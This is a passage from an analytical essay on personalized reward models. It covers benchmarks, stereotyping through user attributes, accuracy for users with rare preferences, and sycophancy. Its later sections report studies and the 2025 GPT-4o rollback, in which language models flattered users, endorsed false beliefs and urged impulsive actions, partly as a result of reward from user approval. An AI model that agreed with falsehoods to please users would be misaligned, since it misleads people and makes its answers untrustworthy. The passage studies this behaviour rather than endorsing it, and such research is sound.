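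A second, similarly named benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is meant to isolate personal needs. It uses 2,830 questions from a dataset that lists what each questioner wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. The questions came from real people, but none of them chose between the answers.

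Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. Coverage of the personal points averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for the preferred answers and between 1.44 and 1.49 for the rejected ones, so the construction worked as intended. The preferred answers were also rated as more helpful, with averages of at least 4.89 compared with at most 4.55 for the rejected ones, although Ma and colleagues describe the general quality of the two kinds of answer as equivalent. A reward model could use this difference to pick the preferred answer without knowing anything about the user.

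The best score was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Because the main tests left out the user's profile, this score shows how often the model can guess what a person wants from the question and general good sense, not how well it uses personal information. Classifiers that saw only features of writing style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, were right between 61% and 65% of the time, so style also explains part of the score. When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of what the user wanted, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, which shows that the difficulty lay in inferring the criteria rather than applying them.

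Ma and colleagues tested five kinds of trained reward model on three subject areas. Adding a profile improved 12 of the 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter base model but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark produce better answers. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, in a second test, to train that language model. A judge then rated the results against the users' lists. The rank correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.26 in the first test and 0.37 in the second, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The highest correlation for either half of PersonalRewardBench was 0.14. With six models, a correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results don't establish the paper's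 claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts practical performance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both tests of answer quality.

Real users' judgments of the finished answers are better evidence. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with four language models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two were trained directly on PRISM comparisons, one on everyone's pooled choices and one with a learned vector for each participant. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but preferred the personalized one to the pooled one by only a small margin. The experiment used no separate reward model, and some participants' tastes may have changed in two years, but the result agrees with the small gains that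 reward models show on PRISM.

### Why simulated users are easier to predict

Variational preference learning beat pooling by 25 points with two simulated users, while the best personalized reward model on PRISM gained about two points. Much of the difference arises because researchers often remove the pairs on which simulated users agree, which leaves a larger share of comparisons that involve disagreement.

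The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model already knows the two types of rater and has seen five of a user's choices. If every comparison is between a brief and a detailed answer, those choices raise its accuracy from 58% to 89%. Now suppose only one comparison in five involves length, and both types make the same choices in the rest. For a third of users, none of the five choices will involve length, so accuracy on length comparisons rises only to 75%. Since these are a fifth of all comparisons, overall accuracy improves by about 3 points instead of 31.

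Simulated users who always follow one rule are also perfectly consistent. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each user's own choices. For these simulated users, the upper limit on accuracy is 100%. The limit is lower for real people, who change their minds, misread answers and choose almost at random when two answers are equally good.

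In some simulations, the link between a person's attributes and choices comes entirely from a language model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes giving GPT-4o the survey responses of real PRISM participants and having it choose between answers in their place. A reward model trained on such data learns GPT-4o's predictions of how people with those attributes choose. *Drift* (2025) warns that even real participants' profiles may not match the preferences behind their choices. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants, it recovered the overall ranking of the four language models but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow.

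Real users also supply much less data than simulations, which can produce thousands of comparisons per user on as many subjects as researchers want. *EXACT* (2026) reports a test in which each of ten PRISM participants had their own reward model, with about 20 comparisons per participant. Average accuracy was between 50% and 59%, depending on the base model.

A pooled model may also personalize a little without any user information. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn which kind of answer suits each kind of prompt. In a simulation that gives every user the same prompts, the prompt gives the pooled model no information about the user's preferences.

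Finally, PRISM may understate how much personalization could help in ordinary use. The models were told to keep answers under 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings. This removed most of the contrast between brief and detailed answers, and a preference for one or the other is one of the easiest to infer from a few choices.

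## Stereotyping

Stereotyping means treating a person as a group average instead of using evidence about them. It is a risk with an attribute-conditioned reward model because the model's only information about a user is which groups the user belongs to. People who object to being stereotyped may have different complaints, and each needs a different remedy.

### What the complaint can mean

A reward model may favour brief answers for a user because the user is younger. In the running example, younger raters choose the brief answer 66% of the time, but 30% of them are type B, who usually want detail.

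The user might complain that the group average is wrong. The raters in the training data may have been unusual, or a prompted judge may have reproduced a cliché about young people. Better data about younger users would fix this.

The average might instead be right for the group but wrong for a particular user. A younger type B user, for example, gets brief answers but would reject them nine times in ten. Evidence about that user would help, but more data about other young people would not.

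A user might also object to being judged by age at all, however accurate the prediction is. They want the system to respond to their choices rather than their age. Philosophers have discussed this complaint more than the other two.

*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) defines stereotyping more broadly, as judging a person by real or apparent group membership, and leaves open whether it is wrong. Its main example is Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia. In 1965, managers there told employees not to serve troublemakers, and the employees refused to serve anyone who looked gay or did not conform to gender norms. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, protested with leaflets, which Beeghly reads as a demand that employees judge customers by their behaviour. Even if these customers had caused more trouble on average, one who had caused none would still have had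 reason to object to being refused.

But a general rule against judging people by their group would forbid too much. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store and expects help from a stranger in an official-looking uniform. The child knows only the stranger's apparent group, and the stranger may be shopping on a lunch break. Yet the child is not prejudiced or disrespectful, harms nobody and does not entrench oppression. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals may help explain when stereotyping is wrong, but cannot explain it alone.

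Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that we can generalize about people and still treat them as individuals. On his view, treating people as individuals means respecting a morally important property that they have, which he explains using the philosophy of autonomy. For a reward model, this suggests asking whether users can change how the system treats them through their own choices. Beeghly accepts that Eidelson's account avoids condemning cases like the child's, but argues that it does not provide a complete theory of wrongful stereotyping.

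Some uses of attributes deserve more concern than others. A wrong guess about answer length does a user little harm, and the user can easily correct it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites evidence of more serious effects in language models. Users whom the models assume to be men get longer and more detailed answers than those assumed to be women. College and neighbourhood recommendations also match where users actually study and live less well for Black users than for white users.

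A reward model could learn a similar pattern from accurate data. If female raters chose shorter explanations of investments slightly more often than male raters did, the system could learn to give all women less financial information.

### The argument against attribute conditioning

The argument against conditioning a reward model on attributes has four premises:

1. **People with the same attributes get the same scores.** This is true by construction.
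2. **People with the same attributes often want different things.** The studies of individual judgements support this, since single attributes usually explained little of the disagreement among raters.
3. **Some users therefore get answers that suit other people.** This happened in the running example when the model conditioned on age.
4. **It is wrong to serve people according to other people's preferences.** This premise is the most open to dispute.

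The usual reply is that developers can legitimately use a base rate, the rate of a preference in the user's group, until they have better evidence. A developer has to predict something for a new user. A system that ignores attributes such as age still bases its prediction on other people, but it uses the average of all raters instead of a narrower group. When nothing else is known about the user, relying on a base rate does not displace any evidence about them, so it is not stereotyping in the sense defined at the start.

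This reply holds only under two conditions. First, better evidence must be able to change the prediction. A purely attribute-conditioned reward model fails this condition, because its scores would stay the same even after a hundred contrary choices by the user. Second, the developer must lack an easy way to get better evidence. In the running example, one earlier choice was far more informative than the user's age, so asking the user a single question could be more informative than using the base rate. The reply therefore justifies attributes as a starting point in a model that also uses past choices, but not relying on them indefinitely.

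The difference shows when a user's stated politics conflict with their past choices. Suppose users ask for political podcasts and choose between two answers, one recommending conservative shows and the other progressive ones. Half of all raters call themselves conservative. Of these, 80% prefer conservative shows, compared with 20% of the other raters. Everyone picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. A new user says they are conservative but keeps picking the progressive shows. The table gives the predicted probability that this user will pick the conservative shows next.

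| Progressive choices so far | Model given politics only | Model given past choices only | Model given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 50% | 74% |
| One | 74% | 18% | 35% |
| Two | 74% | 11% | 14% |

When the model receives both the user's politics and the user's choices, one choice is enough to reverse its prediction, and after two the political label hardly matters. The model that receives only the user's politics keeps recommending conservative shows no matter how often the user rejects them.

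The label slows learning about this user, but it gives a better first guess for the 80% of conservatives who prefer conservative shows. The base rate affects how quickly the user's choices outweigh the label. If the model had learned a rate of 99% instead, it would still predict a 54% chance that the user would choose a conservative show after two progressive choices. An exaggerated group average can therefore do lasting harm even in a model that takes the user's choices into account.

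The calculation assumes that the choices reflect a stable taste. The user may have just wanted to hear the other side that week, and two choices about podcasts may say little about what the user wants from an answer on housing or schools. The system could ask the user when the label and the choices conflict.

### Language models that answer for a survey respondent

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models preserve the differences between people who share attributes. The models answered survey questions as if they were the users, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The study used 55 questions and 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Seven models answered first with no information about the respondent and then with a profile listing attributes such as age, education,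 occupation and continent. Accuracy was the correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's own, averaged over respondents.

They also measured how often a model pulled people towards their group:

homogenization rate = share of people for whom ‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

Here m is the model's list of answers for a person, h is the person's own list, and c is the centre of the person's group, meaning the group's median answer to each question. The bars denote distance. The rate is the share of people whom the model places closer to the centre of their group than they really are. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another person from the same group, the rate was about 50%.

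In a third condition, the model read a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which the user mentioned the same attributes along the way. The table shows averages over the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: conversation | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% |
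| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles improved accuracy in five models, and those models pulled between 55% and 83% of people towards the centre of their group. For all six attributes, these rates were significantly higher with the real group labels than with labels shuffled 10,000 times.

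A profile contains no information about how a respondent differs from others with the same attributes, so it is sensible to predict the group's median answers for everyone in it. A model that did this would have a homogenization rate close to 100%. Imitating a random member of the group instead would lower the rate to about 50%, but would usually predict the individual less well. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by sacrificing individuality, but a high rate does not show that a model ignored evidence about the person.

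On another measure, with profiles, five of the seven models showed larger differences between groups than the human respondents did. This result is harder to excuse, and it supports the complaint that the averages themselves are wrong.

Conversations lowered the homogenization rate in every model, from an average of 66% to 44%. But in most models, accuracy was lower with conversations than with profiles, and in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 it was lower than with no information at all. The accuracy figures therefore do not support Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that conversation preserves individuality better than a compact list of attributes. GPT-5 wrote the users' side of the conversations from the demographic profiles, so the text contained no evidence of the respondents' actual values.

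The researchers also compared profiles with 80 real conversations from PRISM. All four models they tested gave answers farther from the group's centre with the conversations than with the profiles, and the difference was significant for three. The comparison measured only distance from the centre, not whether the answers fitted the individuals better.

In a small test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 both the profile and statements of values from the survey. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, although such statements might be expected to make the model's answers more individual. They caution that the values were correlated with demographics and that the profile was still in the prompt.

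### Different scores for the same answer

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tested three reward models directly. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each of 127 questions without any information about the user. Each reward model then scored every answer, first with no description of the user and then with each of six psychological descriptions. The descriptions included a distressed user who was anxious and sought reassurance, and a driven user who focused on achievement and action.

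The table gives the change in score that each description caused, measured in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues argue that one reward model favours vulnerable users and the other two penalize them. They warn that a language model trained on these scores would learn to prioritize or neglect such users, depending on which reward model the developer chose.

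The researchers judge the reward models by what they call state-invariance, which requires an answer to get the same score whoever the user is. A personalized reward model violates this by design. The principle also conflicts with their own view that an anxious user may need reassurance while a confident one may need action steps. If that is right, an answer without reassurance is worse for the anxious user and should score lower for that user. Invariance is reasonable for qualities that do not depend on the user, such as whether a calculation is correct.

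The reward models scored only one answer per question, so the experiment also cannot show whether a description changes which answer wins. A description that lowers the reward of every possible answer by the same amount changes neither the predicted choices nor the language model that the standard training objective would ideally produce. DeBERTa's and Skywork's scores fell about as much for the driven user as for the distressed one, so perhaps any description would have lowered them. As in Elle's test, the reward models' training had not linked descriptions of people to those people's choices.

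A better test would score two answers, y and y′, for users from two groups, a and b:

shift = [r(x, y, a) − r(x, y′, a)] − [r(x, y, b) − r(x, y′, b)]

Anything a description adds equally to both answers cancels out. The developer can then compare the shift with how the two groups choose. In the running example, the reward gap in favour of the brief answer is 0.66 for younger raters and 0 for older ones, so the correct shift is 0.66. A shift of 2 would exaggerate the difference between the groups. On an arithmetic question, a shift towards the wrong answer would be a fault even if one group had chosen that answer more often.

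To check whether the reward model uses evidence about the individual, the developer could keep the attributes fixed and reverse the user's past choices. If the gap between the answers' scores hardly changed, the model would be treating the user as an average group member despite evidence to the contrary. A reward model that passed both tests would be personalizing accurately, but the developer would still have to decide whether the attribute should affect this kind of answer. That depends on what the group could lose, as the example of financial information showed.

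### Groups learned from choices

A latent-variable reward model doesn't need anyone's age or race as input, but it still generalizes from groups. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, defines statistical profiling as predicting individuals' behavior from the group they can be assigned to. A preference type is such a group. Unlike a prediction from age, a prediction from a preference type is based on something the user did, and the user's later choices can overturn it.

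Problems arise when a type combines several tastes. Suppose type A raters also tend to like an informal tone. After a user picks one brief answer, the model predicts that the user probably wants informality too, although the user has made no choice about tone. Someone who likes brief, formal answers fits neither type. Adding more types could help, but only if enough raters share that combination for the model to learn it. PAL's blends of prototypes allow more variety but cannot represent tastes outside the range of those prototypes.

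Rare tastes also take more evidence to recognize. In the running example, 40% of people are type B, and one choice of a detailed answer lowers the predicted probability that the user will choose a brief answer next time to 21%. If only 5% were type B, the same choice would lower it only to 64%, because most people who chose a detailed answer once would be type A users making an unusual choice. A second detailed choice would lower it to 25%. These predictions are right on average, but type B users would keep getting the brief answers that the majority prefers for longer because their taste is rare.

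### Accuracy for people with rare preferences

That calculation assumes the model already knows both types perfectly. In practice, it also has fewer comparisons to learn a rare type from. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in trained reward models, using simulated users. In DSP, a dataset of answers in different styles, 60% of users favoured one style, 25% favoured another, and 5% favoured each of three others. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences came from a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. The paper defined the minority as the 15% of users whose choices other users shared least.

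The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned vector for each known user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
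| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Variational preference learning and Group Preference Optimization both infer a user's preferences from past choices. They served the minority little better than pooling did on DSP, and worse than pooling did on PersonalLLM. On DSP, their scores were close to the pooled model's for both groups of users. A model that did not use the user's information, as in posterior collapse, would produce this pattern. Variational preference learning was 81% accurate overall on PersonalLLM, but its accuracy for the minority was about chance.

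Dong and colleagues also concluded that these two methods do not ensure fairness for minority users, whom they define as people whose choices a majority vote predicts less than half the time.

PAFO, short for Pareto fairness optimization, aims to help the minority without making the majority worse off. It starts from a reward model with a learned vector for each user and a few of the user's past choices in its input:

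1. Train this model on everyone's comparisons. Because the majority supplies most of them, the result serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on each minority group's comparisons, which produces a specialist for that group.
3. Train a single model on everyone's comparisons again. For each one, the loss also penalizes differences between the model's predicted probability and that of the specialist for the user's group.

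The trained model does not need a label for the user's group. Compared with the model that learns a vector for each user, PAFO raised minority accuracy by about 5 points on both datasets without lowering majority accuracy. Simply giving minority comparisons more weight in training raised minority accuracy to 73.3% on PersonalLLM and 72.7% on DSP, but lowered majority accuracy on DSP by 2 points. For the PersonalLLM minority, PAFO beat this simpler method by 5 of 300 test comparisons, a difference that could easily be chance.

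Specialist models trained only for the minority were much more accurate for that group, at 86.7% and 82.7%, but accuracy for the majority on DSP fell to 49.4%. The single model therefore learned only part of what the data contained about minority preferences.

PAFO would be hard to apply to real users because its training requires identifying who belongs to the minority. For PersonalLLM, the researchers identified these users by checking what every other simulated user would have chosen between the same answers, but real users seldom judge the same pairs. PAFO was also tested on users who had supplied training data, so the results do not cover new users, who have no learned vector. Other evidence does not show how real people with rare tastes fare either. None of the five real people in Dong and colleagues' study was a minority user by the definition they use.

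### Identities inferred from stereotyped topics

Like a preference type, a user vector may correlate with a demographic group even if nobody entered that group as an input, and reading the vector's values won't reveal the correlation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found hidden inferences of this kind in three language models, but they did not test reward models.

The researchers created 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some conversations mentioned only neutral items, such as bread, while others mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. To detect what a model had inferred about the user, they used probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on introductions in which users either stated their group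 or did not.

After conversations that included stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 model classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When a user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, which suggests that the model had inferred something about the user and that the probe wasn't just detecting Asian food as a subject. Asking a chatbot what it has inferred would be a poor way to find out, because when users asked directly what their race, gender or other attribute was, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers.

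In other conversations, users stated their identity at the start and then discussed items associated with a different group. According to the probes, Llama still assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to requests for advice or stories mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than after neutral conversations. A generalization about hobbies had outweighed what users said about themselves, but the defence of base rates requires the opposite.

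The researchers could correct this by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's activations. The model then treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations. The same technique did not work for users who had not stated a group. Steering the model towards "no information" made its answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

Developers could similarly probe a reward model's user vectors by training a classifier to predict gender or race from them. Accurate predictions would not prove stereotyping, because real differences in taste between groups would also make them possible, so developers would also need a test like the one proposed for text profiles, which varies only the cues to a user's identity. Training the classifier would, however, require demographic data from some users, which developers may have chosen a latent-variable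 model to avoid collecting.

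## Sycophantic tailoring

Better evidence about an individual reduces stereotyping, but it can worsen sycophantic tailoring, in which the system agrees with a user it should have corrected. If a reward model learns that a user tends to choose answers that confirm their mistakes, it predicts the user's choices more accurately, but its scores become a worse guide for training a language model.

### When agreement is a fault

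Agreeing with a user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, judges agreement by the claim it endorses. A language model grader labels each claim a user makes, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The grader also records the opposite error, challenging a sound claim.

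In one example, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to open multiple accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. The anger is justified, so sympathy is appropriate, but the reviews would be fake. A good answer sympathizes and suggests a single honest review with documentation. A sycophantic answer treats the plan as a fair warning to other tenants. An answer can also fail by helping with the plan without mentioning that the reviews would be fake.

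Personalization can change an answer's style, its emphasis or its claims. Suppose a parent has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how they do so:

- **Length and tone.** The answer can be brief for one parent and gentle for another, as long as both learn that scientists strongly reject the link.
- **Emphasis.** One parent might get more about the original study, which a journal retracted for fraud, and another more about the known causes of autism.
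- **What the answer presents as true.** An answer that calls the link "still debated" because this parent seems to believe in it is sycophantic.

Emphasis is the hardest of these to judge. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for framing information too much from the user's point of view, and accepts that "too much" is a value judgement. Two accurate accounts of a tax policy can stress different effects, but an account that omits the main objection to the user's side would mislead. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with a memory of the user, similarly counts it as sycophancy when a model always takes the user's side in moral or social disputes. It also tests whether a model confirms memories of the user that it does not have.

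Tone can also affect substance. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, warns that training on approval teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Comparisons make it hard to separate what Ryan and colleagues call content and presentation, because they record which answer a user chose but not why. For example, a user may choose an answer containing a falsehood only because it is warm.

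### How accurate prediction can reward falsehood

Personalization may promote sycophancy because personalized reward models aim to predict each person's choices. If some people choose agreement over accuracy, a reward model that predicts their choices well must score agreeing answers higher for them. A language model trained on those scores will then agree with them more. This conclusion depends mainly on whether people do prefer agreement to accuracy, and how strongly.

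Suppose a user states a false belief and the system can either correct it or agree with it. The correct answer scores 1 point higher on quality, but agreement earns a bonus of 1.5 from 20% of users and 0.125 from the other 80%. The average bonus is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.4, so a pooled reward model that uses the average scores the correct answer 0.6 higher for everyone. A personalized model scores the correct answer 0.875 higher for most users, but scores agreement 0.5 higher for the 20% who value it most.

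When most users prefer agreement, personalization instead protects the minority who don't. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 higher than a false answer that agrees with the user, before any bonus for agreement. If 60% of users give agreement a bonus of 2 and the other 40% give it none, the average bonus is 1.2, so the pooled model favours the false answer by 0.2 for everyone. A personalized model favours the correct answer by 1 for the 40%.

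The table shows how often a language model would give the false answer after training with β = 5, if it began by giving each answer half the time.

| Users | Bonus for agreement | False answers with pooling | False answers with personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: 20% | 1.5 | 5% | 92% |
| First population: 80% | 0.125 | 5% | 1% |
| Second population: 60% | 2 | 73% | 99% |
| Second population: 40% | 0 | 73% | 1% |

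Personalization raises the overall share of false answers from 5% to 19% in the first population and lowers it from 73% to 60% in the second. In both, it concentrates the false answers on the users who are most inclined to choose them. (A pooled model trained on the choices themselves would learn nearly the same reward gaps as one that averages the bonuses, 0.58 in favour of the correct answer in the first population and 0.19 in favour of the false one in the second.)

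Most people who pick a false answer presumably think it is true, so their choice is not evidence that they want the system to mislead them. Giving them more false answers therefore does not respect their wishes. A user who knowingly asks for encouragement, or for help arguing one side of a debate, can more reasonably be said to be getting what they want.

### Agreement in preference data

To test whether people prefer agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, paid raters chose the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, raters from five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

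The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gaps are in percentage points, and the last column includes only inappropriate agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 2.0 |
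| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, but much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, for instance, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were also 0.7 to 4.1 points less likely to challenge a valid claim. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of unwarranted correction.

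The last column can also be expressed as a win rate. In about a fifth of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, and voters chose that answer 55% of the time. That rate was 58% for HH-RLHF and 50% for Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two answers may also have differed in other ways, such as length or clarity.

However, averages can hide larger effects. When people made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was 23.4 points more agreeable in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points less agreeable in Community Alignment. The difference may come from the people, their prompts or the instructions they received.

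Personalization depends on how much people differ, but the study did not link each rater's choices, so it cannot show how much raters differ. A gap of 2 points could mean either that everyone has the same slight preference for agreement or that a tenth of raters have a gap of 20 points and the rest have none, which would resemble the first population in the example.

There is some evidence that users differ in how much they prefer agreement. The grader also rated how open users seemed to feedback, based on their messages, and those who seemed defensive or wanted validation generally preferred agreement more strongly. In Chatbot Arena, users who made an invalid claim but invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. But this openness is visible in the prompt, so even a pooled reward model could learn to flatter defensive users. Openness may also reflect a mood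 rather than a lasting trait.

### From a biased reward to a sycophantic model

A slight preference for agreement does not always make a language model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it does. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. At the exact optimum of the standard training objective, that probability changes by

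p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here M₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ exceeds M₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood, p is close to 0, so training has little agreement to amplify.

With a small β, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With a larger β, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and all score 0. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score −1 while 10% score +3. Agreeing answers score 0.6 lower on average, and training with β = 0.1 makes them slightly rarer. Training with β = 1 raises their share from 50% to 70% because it favours the few that score +3. Checking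 only average scores could therefore miss a reward model that will cause sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also measured sycophancy in trained reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. With best-of-N sampling, drawing more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This is direct evidence about reward models, but the models were pooled, so it does not show what personalization adds.

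Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the prompt's misconception. An independent rater is less likely to share it. Latent-variable reward models usually learn about users from this kind of data, since users choose between answers to their own questions. If the conjecture is right, the problem would arise even among users who don't want flattery and sincerely choose the answers they believe.

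A scoring rule can encourage sycophancy without mentioning agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules from 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony. The rule for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, they trained a small Llama model with a judge that followed the rule, and again with a judge that followed a rule favouring the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasized and 36.9% with their opposites. The largest gap was 6 points, for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a judge given a text profile that says a user "values supportive answers" could penalize corrections in the same way.

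### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product involved user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

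The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example's terms, the bonus for agreement grew relative to the lead for quality. The company calls this an early assessment, and its account does not isolate the effect of the ratings because it changed several things at once.

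OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Small-scale trials suggested that users liked the new model, and none of the pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. A personalized reward model could pass its tests despite the same problem, since it is usually judged by how well it predicts users' choices.

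The reward was not personalized, so the episode shows that optimizing for approval can cause sycophancy without a model of the individual user. OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence that memory broadly increases it.

### Language models that read about the user

Jain and colleagues studied the effect of personal information more systematically, but in language models that receive it as text, not in trained reward models. They collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They asked five language models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

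Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
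| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Memory profiles had the largest effect on sycophancy in three models. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this may have mattered more than the information about the user. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. Long conversations raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models, even when the conversations had nothing to do with the student.

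Framing depended more on information about the individual. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations did not raise the ratings overall, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. A very accurate inference raised the rating by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, compared with no inference.

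Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages written for 953 invented users. Each message contained a doubtful claim, such as a student's plan to build a college essay around an unsupported statistic. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the match between the profile and the message seems to matter more than the presence of a profile.

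The design probably exaggerates the effect. A language model wrote each message by looking for a trait in the user's profile that would make disagreement awkward, such as expertise or political identity. The matching profile therefore contained that trait, while another user's profile usually did not. None of the messages made a valid claim, so the test also cannot show whether profiles increased agreement with falsehoods in particular or with everything.

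Conversations had smaller effects than profiles. Without a profile, long conversations full of personal details raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversations came from a different user. A conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

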